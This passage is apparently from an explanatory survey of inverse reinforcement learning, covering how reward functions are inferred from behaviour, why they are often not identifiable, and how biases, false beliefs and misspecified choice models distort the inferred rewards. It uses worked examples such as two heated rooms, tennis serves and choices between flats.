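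Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much two environments differ using principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional spaces. In each environment, some changes to the reward function cannot be detected from behaviour. The angle measures how far apart the two environments' sets of undetectable changes are, leaving out constants. It is about 37 degrees for the rooms before and after the rewiring, and less than half a degree for the two buildings. If the angle is large enough and the inferred rewards explain both records closely enough, those rewards will work well under any dynamics. Rewards inferred from a single environment are guaranteed to work well only under small changes to it.

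### Restricting the form of the reward

One environment can be enough if the reward depends only on the situation. In room A, the log of the ratio of the two buttons' probabilities is 0.5. If the buttons themselves don't matter to the person, the difference in probability must come entirely from where they lead, so B has a value 1 higher than A. An hour in B therefore has a reward 1 higher than an hour in A, which is correct.

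The observer can partly test this assumption, because if it holds, the presses in room B must imply the same difference in value as those in the other room. If the person disliked the effort of pressing "switch", the estimates from the two rooms would differ. But a person who enjoyed entering B and disliked leaving it would pass the test, and the observer would wrongly attribute their behaviour to the heating.

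The situations must also be linked through people's choices. Suppose someone's day alternates between mornings at home and evenings out. No choice can lead to a morning instead of an evening, so with a discount factor of 0.5, adding 1 to every morning's reward and subtracting 2 from every evening's would not change their behaviour. Cao and colleagues show that this kind of separation always leaves the rewards undetermined.

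A deadline can substitute for a second environment, provided that the reward function stays the same as the deadline approaches. Suppose the person is about to leave the building and doesn't care which room they leave from. Under the true rewards they would press each button half the time, whereas under the shaped rewards someone in A would press "switch" 88 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which this works, but the observer has to know how much the person cares about where they end up.

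If the reward function can change over time, there is a new ambiguity at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the end of the record and works backwards for as long as one reward function can explain the behaviour, then starts a new period. They prove that no other explanation has fewer changes. They also consider rewards that are mixtures of a few unknown features, and look for the smallest number of features that fits. Simplicity is a reason to prefer an explanation, but not evidence that people's wishes are simple. If someone's tastes had drifted gradually, the first method could report a few sudden changes.

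### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The adversarial imitation described earlier ends without a useful reward function. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine found a way round this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their discriminator calculates a score f for each step and estimates the probability that the step came from the human demonstrator as

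exp(f) ÷ (exp(f) + probability that the machine would take this action).

When the imitation is perfect, this is one half, as in ordinary adversarial imitation, but now because exp(f) equals the action's probability. The score is then the log of the policy, which mixes what the person wants with where the actions lead. Fu and colleagues therefore build the score from two functions, g and h:

f = g(situation) + discount factor × h(next situation) − h(situation).

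The terms with h have the form of potential shaping and are meant to absorb the effects of the dynamics, leaving the reward in g. In room A, the scores for "stay" and "switch" are −0.97 and −0.47. Since g is the same for both buttons, the gap of 0.5 must come from h. This makes h(B) 1 higher than h(A), and g(B) 1 higher than g(A). If g could also depend on the button, any h would fit. Rawat and Rust explain that in the serial-fiction study, the zero payoff for stopping determines the shaping term instead.

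Fu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot. They inferred a reward function from demonstrations of normal walking, then used it to train a robot with two disabled legs, which had to find a different gait. The damaged robot learned to move forward, though not as well as when it trained on the true reward. It failed to learn when the inferred reward could also depend on the action.

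The theoretical guarantee is narrow. It applies when the outcome of each action is certain, the true reward depends only on the situation, and choices link the situations. Cao and colleagues found that the original conditions were unclear about what the actions have to achieve. For example, if there is only one action and what follows is random, every situation may be linked to every other, but a person's behaviour reveals nothing about what they want. Cao and colleagues' corrected version also covers uncertain outcomes, if each situation offers at least as many independent actions as there are situations that could follow it.

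### Predictions that don't need a unique reward

Often the observer only wants to predict what people will do after a particular change. This is safe if all the reward functions that fit the old behaviour give the same prediction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out when they do:

| Change | Do all fitting reward functions predict the same behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Adding amounts fixed in advance to any rewards | Yes |
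| Multiplying every reward by the same positive number | Yes |
| Removing an action, with the dynamics otherwise unchanged | Yes |
| Changing some rewards by a percentage | Only in special cases |
| Adding an action | Only if its reward and dynamics are suitable combinations of existing ones |
| Changing the dynamics | Only in special cases |

Suppose the landlord improves the heating in room B, and the observer knows that this is worth an extra 1 an hour. The observer will predict that a person in A presses "switch" 73 per cent of the time, up from 62, whether using the true rewards or those from the wrong anchor. The predictions match because the two reward functions differed by potential shaping before the change, and they still do after the observer adds the same amounts to both.

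If the observer instead doubles every reward in room B, the true rewards again predict 73 per cent, but the wrong anchor predicts a fall to 59 per cent. The reward function under that anchor has no term for heating in B, so the doubling increases only the cost of leaving B, which makes B less attractive.

Correctly predicting behaviour doesn't guarantee a correct judgement about welfare. If every reward in both rooms doubles, the two reward functions predict the same presses. But for someone who starts in B, the true rewards imply a gain in soft value of 1.68, while the rewards inferred from the wrong anchor imply a loss of 0.32. If amounts fixed in advance are added to the rewards instead, both reward functions give the correct behaviour and the correct change in soft value.

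Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in data on American farmland. An earlier study of when owners plant crops had set some of the costs of changing land use to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added the resale prices of fields, which indicate the value of owning land in a given condition and so help to estimate those costs. Under some assumptions about the land market, the prices were inconsistent with costs of zero. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, which is similar to a tax on fertiliser.

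True restrictions on the reward function make more predictions safe. For example, if crop returns affect an owner's reward through a known formula, an economist can usually predict the owner's response to more volatile prices, even though the added volatility changes the dynamics. If no believable restriction settles the matter, the economist can still report the range of outcomes consistent with the data, as Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues do in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

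## Telling preferences apart from mistakes and false beliefs

All the methods so far rely on a model of how people behave that the observer chose in advance, usually softmax choice. A different model could reverse the conclusion. In the two-room example, an observer who thought that people tend to pick the option they like less would infer from the same button presses that the person prefers the cold.

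An observer may have to work out both what a person wants and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain behaviour using a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits. The observer can learn only the policy from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows this policy completely, so watching for longer cannot help.

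### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is that one such planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. Someone with this planner would press the same buttons whether they loved or hated the heating.

Other planners do respond to rewards but still give absurd explanations. Suppose, for simplicity, that the person always presses "switch" in room A and "stay" in room B. At least five explanations fit:

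| Explanation | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hours in the heated room | Picks the best policy |
| Indifferent | Nothing (every reward is 0) | Presses these buttons regardless |
| Greedy | To press these buttons (1 for these, 0 for the others) | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| Perverse | Not to press these buttons (−1 for these, 0 for the others) | Takes the lowest immediate reward |
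| Reversed | To avoid the heated room | Picks the worst policy |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and perverse explanations degenerate. An observer can construct them for any policy without learning anything about the person. The reversed explanation is more worrying, because it has as much structure as the ordinary one but leads to the opposite recommendation. Potential shaping left the gap in value between two buttons unchanged, but an observer who can't rule out the reversed explanation can't tell which button is better.

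A cautious helper gains little in the worst case by looking for a policy that does fairly well whichever reward function is correct. Suppose the helper takes over the buttons for someone who starts in B, with a discount factor of 0.5. If the person likes the heating, staying in B is worth 2 and leaving for good is worth 1. If they dislike it just as much, the values are −2 and −1. Keeping them in B loses nothing in the first case and 1 in the second, while moving them back and forth loses 2/3 and 1/3. For any policy, the two losses add up to 1, so one of them must be at least 1/2.

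For any reward function and its negative, a policy's regret under one plus its regret under the other also equals the gap between the best and worst policies, so one of the two must be at least half the gap. This holds for the reward function with the largest gap, so every policy has a possible regret of at least half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. The bound describes the worst case and does not imply that the reversed explanation is likely.

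Watching the person in more environments doesn't solve the problem either. Crossing the wires let us reject the shaped rewards. But however the building is wired, someone who dislikes the heating and reliably picks the worst policy will press the same buttons as someone who likes it and picks the best. The indifferent planner can also fit any number of environments, since it can be defined as a list of what the person does in each.

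### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar difficulty whenever several theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. Any explanation that fits gives the policy when the planner is applied to the reward function, a step that might take another 100 bits of program. No explanation can therefore be shorter than 999,900 bits, or it would give a shorter program for the policy. The degenerate explanations are just as easy to build from the policy. The greedy one, for example, needs only the policy, an instruction to give a reward of 1 for following it and 0 otherwise, and an instruction to take the highest immediate reward. If these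 two instructions together take 100 bits, the greedy explanation is at most 1,000,100 bits long, within 200 bits of the shortest possible.

The explanation that most people would accept has to reproduce the same policy and also specify which parts of it are mistakes. If this takes 10,000 more bits than the policy alone, a preference for simpler explanations counts heavily against it. The reversed explanation needs only two extra minus signs, one for the reward function and one for the planner.

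Some of these steps are firmer than others:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy under some planner | Theorem |
| Every policy risks at least half the maximum regret | Theorem |
| The degenerate explanations are among the simplest | Theorem, if the programming language is "reasonable" |
| Reversing an explanation hardly changes its complexity | Theorem, if the programming language is "reasonable" |
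| The explanation people would accept is more complex | Conjecture |

The condition on the language matters because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Somebody could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true explanation and every other explanation takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if operations such as adding a minus sign or finding the largest of several numbers take little code. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but how much code counts as "little" is a matter of judgement.

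In the usual form of a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of ten bits would make the shorter of two opposite explanations about 1,000 times as probable as the other. The theorem allows such a difference but doesn't guarantee that the shorter explanation would be the right one, and the degenerate explanations could still be shorter than both.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer evidence for the conjecture but don't prove it. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include the size of this effect for each product, since it seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake.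 Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people within one culture disagree about which choices between gambles are rational.

### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" they could not have learned from observing behaviour alone. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, and they let an observer choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

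Softmax choice is one such assumption. A much weaker one is that people do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the reversed explanation in the two rooms. A more general candidate is resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and attention. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes it as a shared explanation for many biases. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it will be enough, because explaining biases as efficient in the conditions in which people evolved requires assuming that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

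Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In the "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano argued that nobody knows how to do this in general.

Christiano argued that a machine that predicted people perfectly could imitate them, but to do better than they do, it has to leave out their mistakes. Its model of those mistakes therefore determines everything it will do differently. Better predictions can't supply that model, because a prediction is equally accurate whether the predicted action was wise or foolish. He accepted that simple models of error work well enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for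 designing a city or running a company.

### Learning someone's biases where the goal is known

An observer who knows what a person wants in some tasks can learn how they plan from their behaviour there, then use this to infer what they want in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people moving around grids. Some planned perfectly. Others gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a version that chose actions with softmax noise.

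A neural network learned to turn rewards into policies from 7,000 grids where the researchers supplied the rewards. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in 1,000 other grids. In another version, the researchers supplied no rewards. They trained the network to plan perfectly, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour. The table shows how well a machine would do if it planned perfectly with the inferred rewards, averaged over all types of simulated person:

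| Method | Percentage of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0 |
| Assume softmax choice | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner where rewards are known | 89.5 |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from perfect planning | 86.4 |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6 |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. With nothing to favour sensible planners, the method inferred rewards that were almost worthless, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour when the walls of a grid moved. For people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72 per cent of actions, compared with 62 per cent for the method that was given some of the rewards.

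Learned planners sometimes did worse than an exact planning algorithm. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the exact algorithm led to 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, while the network trained on known rewards led to 86.9 per cent. The exact algorithm even did better for biased people, provided their choices had no noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that, until learned planners improve, observers will need to combine learning with what psychologists already know about particular biases.

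The method also assumes that people plan in the same way whether or not the observer knows their goal. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since people use different rules of thumb for different tasks. A person's mistakes at chess may be a poor guide to their mistakes with money. Calling the reward "known" in some tasks is itself a normative assumption, though sometimes an easy one to accept.

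### Inferring biases and preferences together

The alternative is to specify the possible biases in advance and infer from the data which ones a person has. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for people choosing where to eat, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. In one of their examples, someone takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Someone who simply preferred doughnuts would probably have gone to another branch of the shop that was closer to the start.

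The explanation may be hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first moments of delay and more gently after that. Suppose that a delay of d minutes divides a reward by 1 + d, and that a doughnut is worth 10. At first, the doughnut shop on the route is 4 minutes away and the café is 6, so the diner heads for the café if its reward is above 7 × 10/5 = 14. Three minutes later, the doughnut shop is 1 minute away and the café is 3, so the diner gives in if the café's reward is below 4 × 10/2 = 20. Together, these choices imply that the café is worth between 14 and 20, so the diner prefers it to the doughnut they ate. With a fixed discount factor, the diner would not have changed course, because the café was always two minutes further away than the doughnut shop.

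Evans and colleagues assign a prior probability to each combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise, then update these probabilities with Bayes' rule. In one test, someone ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnut shop. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that this person preferred doughnuts. The full model put the probability that they preferred the café at 0.59, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges thought they preferred the café.

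These figures are close to an even split, so the example mainly shows that counting meals can mislead. The diners were fictional, so they had no real preferences to check the model's inferences against. Agreement with human judges shows that the model's normative assumptions match theirs. That may be what a helper needs, but the judges could also be wrong.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planning a little, acting, and then planning again, so a machine can recognise a goal even from a plan that is failing. A bias can also make preferences easier to infer if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from both, regardless of which is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which they prefer, while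 an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

Some results need only weak assumptions about rationality. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient who may be ill. A doctor's choices in clear cases show very little, but their choices in doubtful cases show how they weigh a missed illness against needless treatment. The paper proves that choices in doubtful cases can reveal this trade-off exactly, even if the person doesn't decide optimally. The person's errors must still be limited in some way, or Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem would apply.

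### Asking people about their mistakes

An observer could also ask people what they want. If a smoker says they want to quit and that they regret every cigarette, it seems unreasonable to infer from their purchases that they are getting what they want.

This suggests an objection to the conjecture that sensible explanations are complex. A complete policy includes what the person would say in reply to any question. "Count an action as a mistake if the person would call it one" is a short rule, so it might add few bits to the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the rule is incomplete, because people assess themselves differently on different occasions. Question order can change how people describe their values. In an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. People also tend to overlook their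 own biases. The rule would need to specify when to ask, in what words and after how much discussion.

Even a complete version of the rule would be a normative assumption. Speech is also behaviour, and the indifferent planner accounts for a smoker saying "I regret that" as easily as it accounts for the smoking. An observer who treats the statement as evidence has assumed that people usually mean what they say about their mistakes. Most people make this reasonable assumption about each other, but no record of behaviour could establish it.

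### Odd wishes or false beliefs

A strange choice may also come from a sensible wish and a false belief. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, then works through the night and still misses it. The student misjudged how long the paper would take. An observer who attributed the late nights to a taste for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

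False beliefs can be just as misleading in the two rooms. Suppose the electrician has crossed the wires in B and nobody tells the person. They still press "stay" there 62 per cent of the time, but pressing it now takes them to the cold room. An observer who assumes they know about the wiring will see someone who tends to leave whichever room they are in, and infer that the person likes change. A helper who relied on this inference would keep walking them back and forth.

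The observer can tell the person about the wiring and watch what they do next. Someone who wanted heat will start pressing "switch" in B, and someone who wanted change will carry on as before. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the same kind of test for a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. She may want the money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by losing to him, and think from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. These wishes are exact opposites, and watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would show which one she has, given the usual assumptions about how people pursue their aims.

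Beliefs also affect what people seem to value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that people value many things only because they expect them to lead to something else. Someone who buys vitamins to prevent colds may appear to want vitamins for their own sake. If the vitamins don't work, a machine that keeps supplying them is acting on the person's false belief, and the purchases don't show that the person would rather have fewer colds.

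Even if experience corrects a person's false beliefs, their behaviour may not reveal all their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero as they learn. In general, an observer can then find out which action the person likes best in each situation, but not how the other actions compare. To learn more, the observer again needs an assumption about the mistakes, such as softmax choice.

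### Tennis serves

Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour alone can't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. But if the rewards are already known, an observer can sometimes infer the beliefs. In professional tennis the rewards are nearly known, since it is safe to assume that the server wants to win the game.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied how leading players choose between serving to the receiver's left, to the right and at the body. They estimated how likely each direction was to succeed, given the score and the directions of recent serves, then calculated the best choices for a player who knew these probabilities. Rafael Nadal won 71 per cent of his service games against Novak Djokovic, and the calculated strategy would have won 91.5 per cent if Djokovic had not adapted to it.

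Anderson and colleagues looked for the beliefs about each serve's chances of success that would make tennis players' actual choices close to optimal. They concluded that players go wrong mainly because they misjudge these chances, not because they choose badly given their beliefs. An observer who didn't know the players' aim might have inferred instead that Nadal likes serving in certain directions.

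The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the players are assumed to look. If Nadal plans for the whole game when serving to Roger Federer, his choices make sense only if he is so pessimistic about his serves that his beliefs imply he will win 64 per cent of these games. He actually won 79 per cent. For most of the ten pairings studied in detail, models in which the server thinks only about the current point or serve fitted the data better and implied less distorted beliefs.

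All three models assume that players choose almost perfectly given their beliefs, so a player who knew the odds but chose carelessly would also appear to have false beliefs. The good fit shows that false beliefs can explain the serves, but asking the players for their estimates would test this directly. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that a player may know things that aren't in the data, such as how tired they are.

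There may also be less error to explain. A tennis server who mixes directions as well as possible should win equally often with each, since otherwise they could win more by using the better one more often. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's results were very close to this prediction. Anderson and colleagues found large differences between directions when they took previous serves into account, but these differences mostly disappeared when they pooled the data. They therefore attribute the disagreement between the two studies largely to the effect of recent serves.

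## What happens when the model of human choice is wrong

The beliefs inferred for tennis players depend on an assumption about how far ahead they plan, and no such behavioural model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that recorded human behaviour differs detectably from data generated with the standard models. The difference between the assumed model and the way people choose is called misspecification. It matters because a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred rewards.

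### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who assumes one behavioural model while the person follows another. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward function that would produce the person's policy under the assumed model. The assumed model is robust to this error if every reward function the observer could find is close enough to the true one, whatever the true one is. The definition also requires that the assumed model leads to good answers when it is correct, and that the person never does anything the model rules out.

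"Close enough" can mean that the inferred and true reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even without an error |
| Softmax choice by someone who expects to choose perfectly later | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often | A wrong σ |
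| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

Suppose the person moving between unheated room A and heated room B presses the better button 90 per cent of the time in A but only 55 per cent in B, where the warmth makes them drowsy. With σ = 1, a softmax observer infers that the better button is better by 2.2 in A and 0.2 in B, when the true difference is 0.5 in both. The observer still identifies the better button in each room. But if the person is equally likely to start in either room, always pressing "stay" is as good as always pressing "switch", whereas the inferred rewards make "switch" look better by 2.

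### A slightly wrong discount factor

Published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, so an observer can easily assume the wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that almost no natural behavioural model is robust to this error, even by the looser standard.

Suppose someone on the way home can stop at a café. The person's discount factor is 0.91 and the observer assumes 0.90. The observer could add 0.90 × x to the reward for entering the café and subtract x from the reward for leaving it. Under the assumed discount factor this is potential shaping, so the behaviour fits equally well whatever x is. But a machine that then plans with the correct factor of 0.91 will see the value of stopping change by

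0.90x − 0.91x = −0.01x.

If x is 1,000, the change is −10. That would turn an advantage of 5 for stopping at the café into an advantage of 5 for going straight home.

A machine avoids this problem if it plans in the same environment with the same wrong factor of 0.90. Under the softmax model, it then picks the action the person takes most often, because the errors in inference and planning cancel out.

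A wrong model of the dynamics can be just as misleading if rewards depend on what happens next. If the neighbour's baby disturbs half of the early nights, as the observer thinks, extreme rewards for waking rested and waking tired can still average 2. If the baby disturbs slightly fewer, the same rewards no longer average 2.

### How far apart two reward functions are

In these results, any change in the best policies is a failure, however small the loss. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measure the distance between reward functions in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They first remove potential shaping and differences in how an action's average reward is divided among its outcomes, since neither affects the ranking of policies. They then scale both reward functions to the same overall size and take half the straight-line distance between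 them.

A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are largely unrelated and about 0.5 apart. A small distance also limits regret, so choosing policies by one reward function can lose only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies under the other.

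By this measure, an observer with the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 in any environment where actions affect what happens next, however small the error is.

Small errors in the observed policy can do even more harm. Someone who very slightly likes the heated room might press "switch" in room A 50.1 per cent of the time, and someone who very slightly dislikes it 49.9 per cent. An observer who misjudges the frequency by 0.2 percentage points could infer the opposite preference, at a distance of 1 from the true one. Excluding reward functions with very small numbers doesn't help, because potential shaping can make the numbers large without making the person care more about which room they are in.

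These are all worst cases, and a single extreme reward function is enough to break a guarantee. In the café example, x had to be 200 times as large as the advantage it reversed. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the inferred rewards could still be close to the true ones in most cases. An observer who can safely rule out extreme reward functions may also get a better guarantee. For example, if the observer of the two rooms knows that the reward depends only on the room, assuming a discount factor of 0.6 instead of the true 0.5 gives an hour of heating a value of 0.83 instead of the true 1.

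### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they also start with a bad case. For any finite record of continuous actions, such as steering angles, they construct a person whose choice probabilities are as close as one likes to the assumed model's but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This person's probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions in the record.

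Real people are unlikely to behave like that, so Hong and colleagues add a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make that action more attractive. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better will never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the average squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the average gap between the person's choice probabilities and the model's. Some simple navigation problems violate the condition.

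They first tested this on simulated people crossing grids that contained lava, a nearby stopping place worth 1 and a goal whose value the observer had to infer. Thirty per cent of moves went in an unintended direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to the future. The error in the inferred value grew at most in proportion to the gap in choice probabilities.

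Ten real people then played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then inferred the pad's position using models of the players that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurate the inferred position.

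Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can have very similar parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists. The first objection matters little in these experiments because the observer had to infer only one number. But that also meant the observer did not have to deal with potential shaping, so the results may not carry over to richer reward functions.

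### Hyperbolic discounting

The standard models assume a fixed discount factor, but many psychological experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically. For example, someone might divide the value of a payment by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives.

Suppose a person values a sum of money by dividing it by one plus the number of days until they receive it. They take 100 pounds today over 150 tomorrow, because the 150 is worth only 150 ÷ 2 = 75 to them. But they prefer 150 pounds in eleven days, worth 150 ÷ 12 = 12.50, to 100 in ten days, worth 100 ÷ 11 ≈ 9.09. If they can reconsider after ten days, they will change their mind and take the 100.

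With a fixed daily discount factor, the first choice requires 100 to be more than 150 times the factor, so the factor must be below 2/3. The second choice requires it to be above 2/3, since the payments are still one day apart.

Softmax choice doesn't remove the contradiction. If the model gives the first choice a probability above one half, it must give the second a probability below one half, so the second counts as a mistake however often the person makes it. The observer could instead change the rewards. With a factor of 0.9, 150 pounds tomorrow is worth 135 today, so taking 100 today must bring an extra reward of at least 35, as if the person urgently needed cash. If they make the same choice tomorrow, the observer must assume that they urgently need cash then too.

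An observer who saw only the first choice would notice no contradiction but could make a much larger error. A daily discount factor below 2/3 implies that a million pounds in 30 days is worth less than 6 pounds today. The person choosing would actually value it at 1,000,000 ÷ 31, or about 32,000 pounds.

Knowing exactly how someone discounts future rewards is still not enough to predict what they will do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later 30. Going home has a reward of 0. With hyperbolic discounting by steps, the full plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so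 going home looks better.

A resolute person follows the original plan and exercises. A naive person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they never join. The observer therefore has to know how the person deals with the conflict as well as how they discount future rewards.

Suppose the observer knows that the person is naive and follows softmax choice. Raising the reward for joining by 15 and lowering both rewards at the gym by 30 leaves all the person's choices the same, because they halve rewards that are one step away. But now suppose a helper wants to recommend what would be best with a consistent discount factor of 0.9. Under the original rewards, joining and exercising is worth

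−1 − 0.9 × 16 + 0.81 × 30 = 8.9.

Under the altered rewards it is worth −3.1, so the helper would advise going home. Skalse and Abate prove that every reward function has a misleading counterpart like this in nearly any environment with a limited number of steps, if the person and the helper discount the first step of delay differently.

### Biases that reveal more

A known bias can make inference easier, as with the optimist who headed for the larger of two rewards near a hole. In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan measured how common this is. They simulated people because nobody can check inferences against a real person's true reward function. In 20 randomly generated problems, an observer watched up to 30 steps and updated its belief about 64 possible reward functions. For seven of eight kinds of bias, the observer learned more from a biased person than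 from a perfectly rational one at some strength of the bias, if it modelled the bias correctly. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

They also simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars however much they cared about speed. An observer typically gave their true reward function a probability of 0.25, no better than a guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the typical probability rose to 0.50.

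Assuming softmax choice when people had one of the other biases could be worse than not watching them at all, because the observer became confident of the wrong answer. But knowing the kind of bias, even without knowing its strength, often gave better results than assuming softmax choice. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another was better than ignoring short-sightedness.

### Options the person never had

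An observer can also be wrong about what someone was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

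The same mistake could mislead the letting agent. Suppose the client sees only flat Z, at 920 pounds and 25 minutes, and flat W, at 940 pounds and 30 minutes. She sensibly chooses Z. If the agent thinks she chose between Z and flat X, at 900 pounds and 20 minutes, it will infer that she likes high rents and long journeys. If it thinks she chose among all three, it has much weaker evidence for such odd tastes, because Z is neither the best nor the worst of them.

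Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of error on simulated grids, with 24 trials of each. They measured how much reward a robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options, on a scale where reaching the goal was worth 2. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, but some averages were much higher:

| Where the best option was | How the robot's list differed from the person's | Average loss |
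|---|---|---|
| On both lists | It left out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| On both lists | It had extra options | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Both | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | It had extra options | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Both | 2.06 |

The last row shows the letting agent's mistake, where the loss in the worst trial was 24.7. Only this kind of error can make the person's choice look like the worst one available, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what they want.

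Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should assume too many options rather than too few, but that isn't always safe. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed they had also considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The robot still lost 0.67, even though its list included all the person's options.

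### What raters judge

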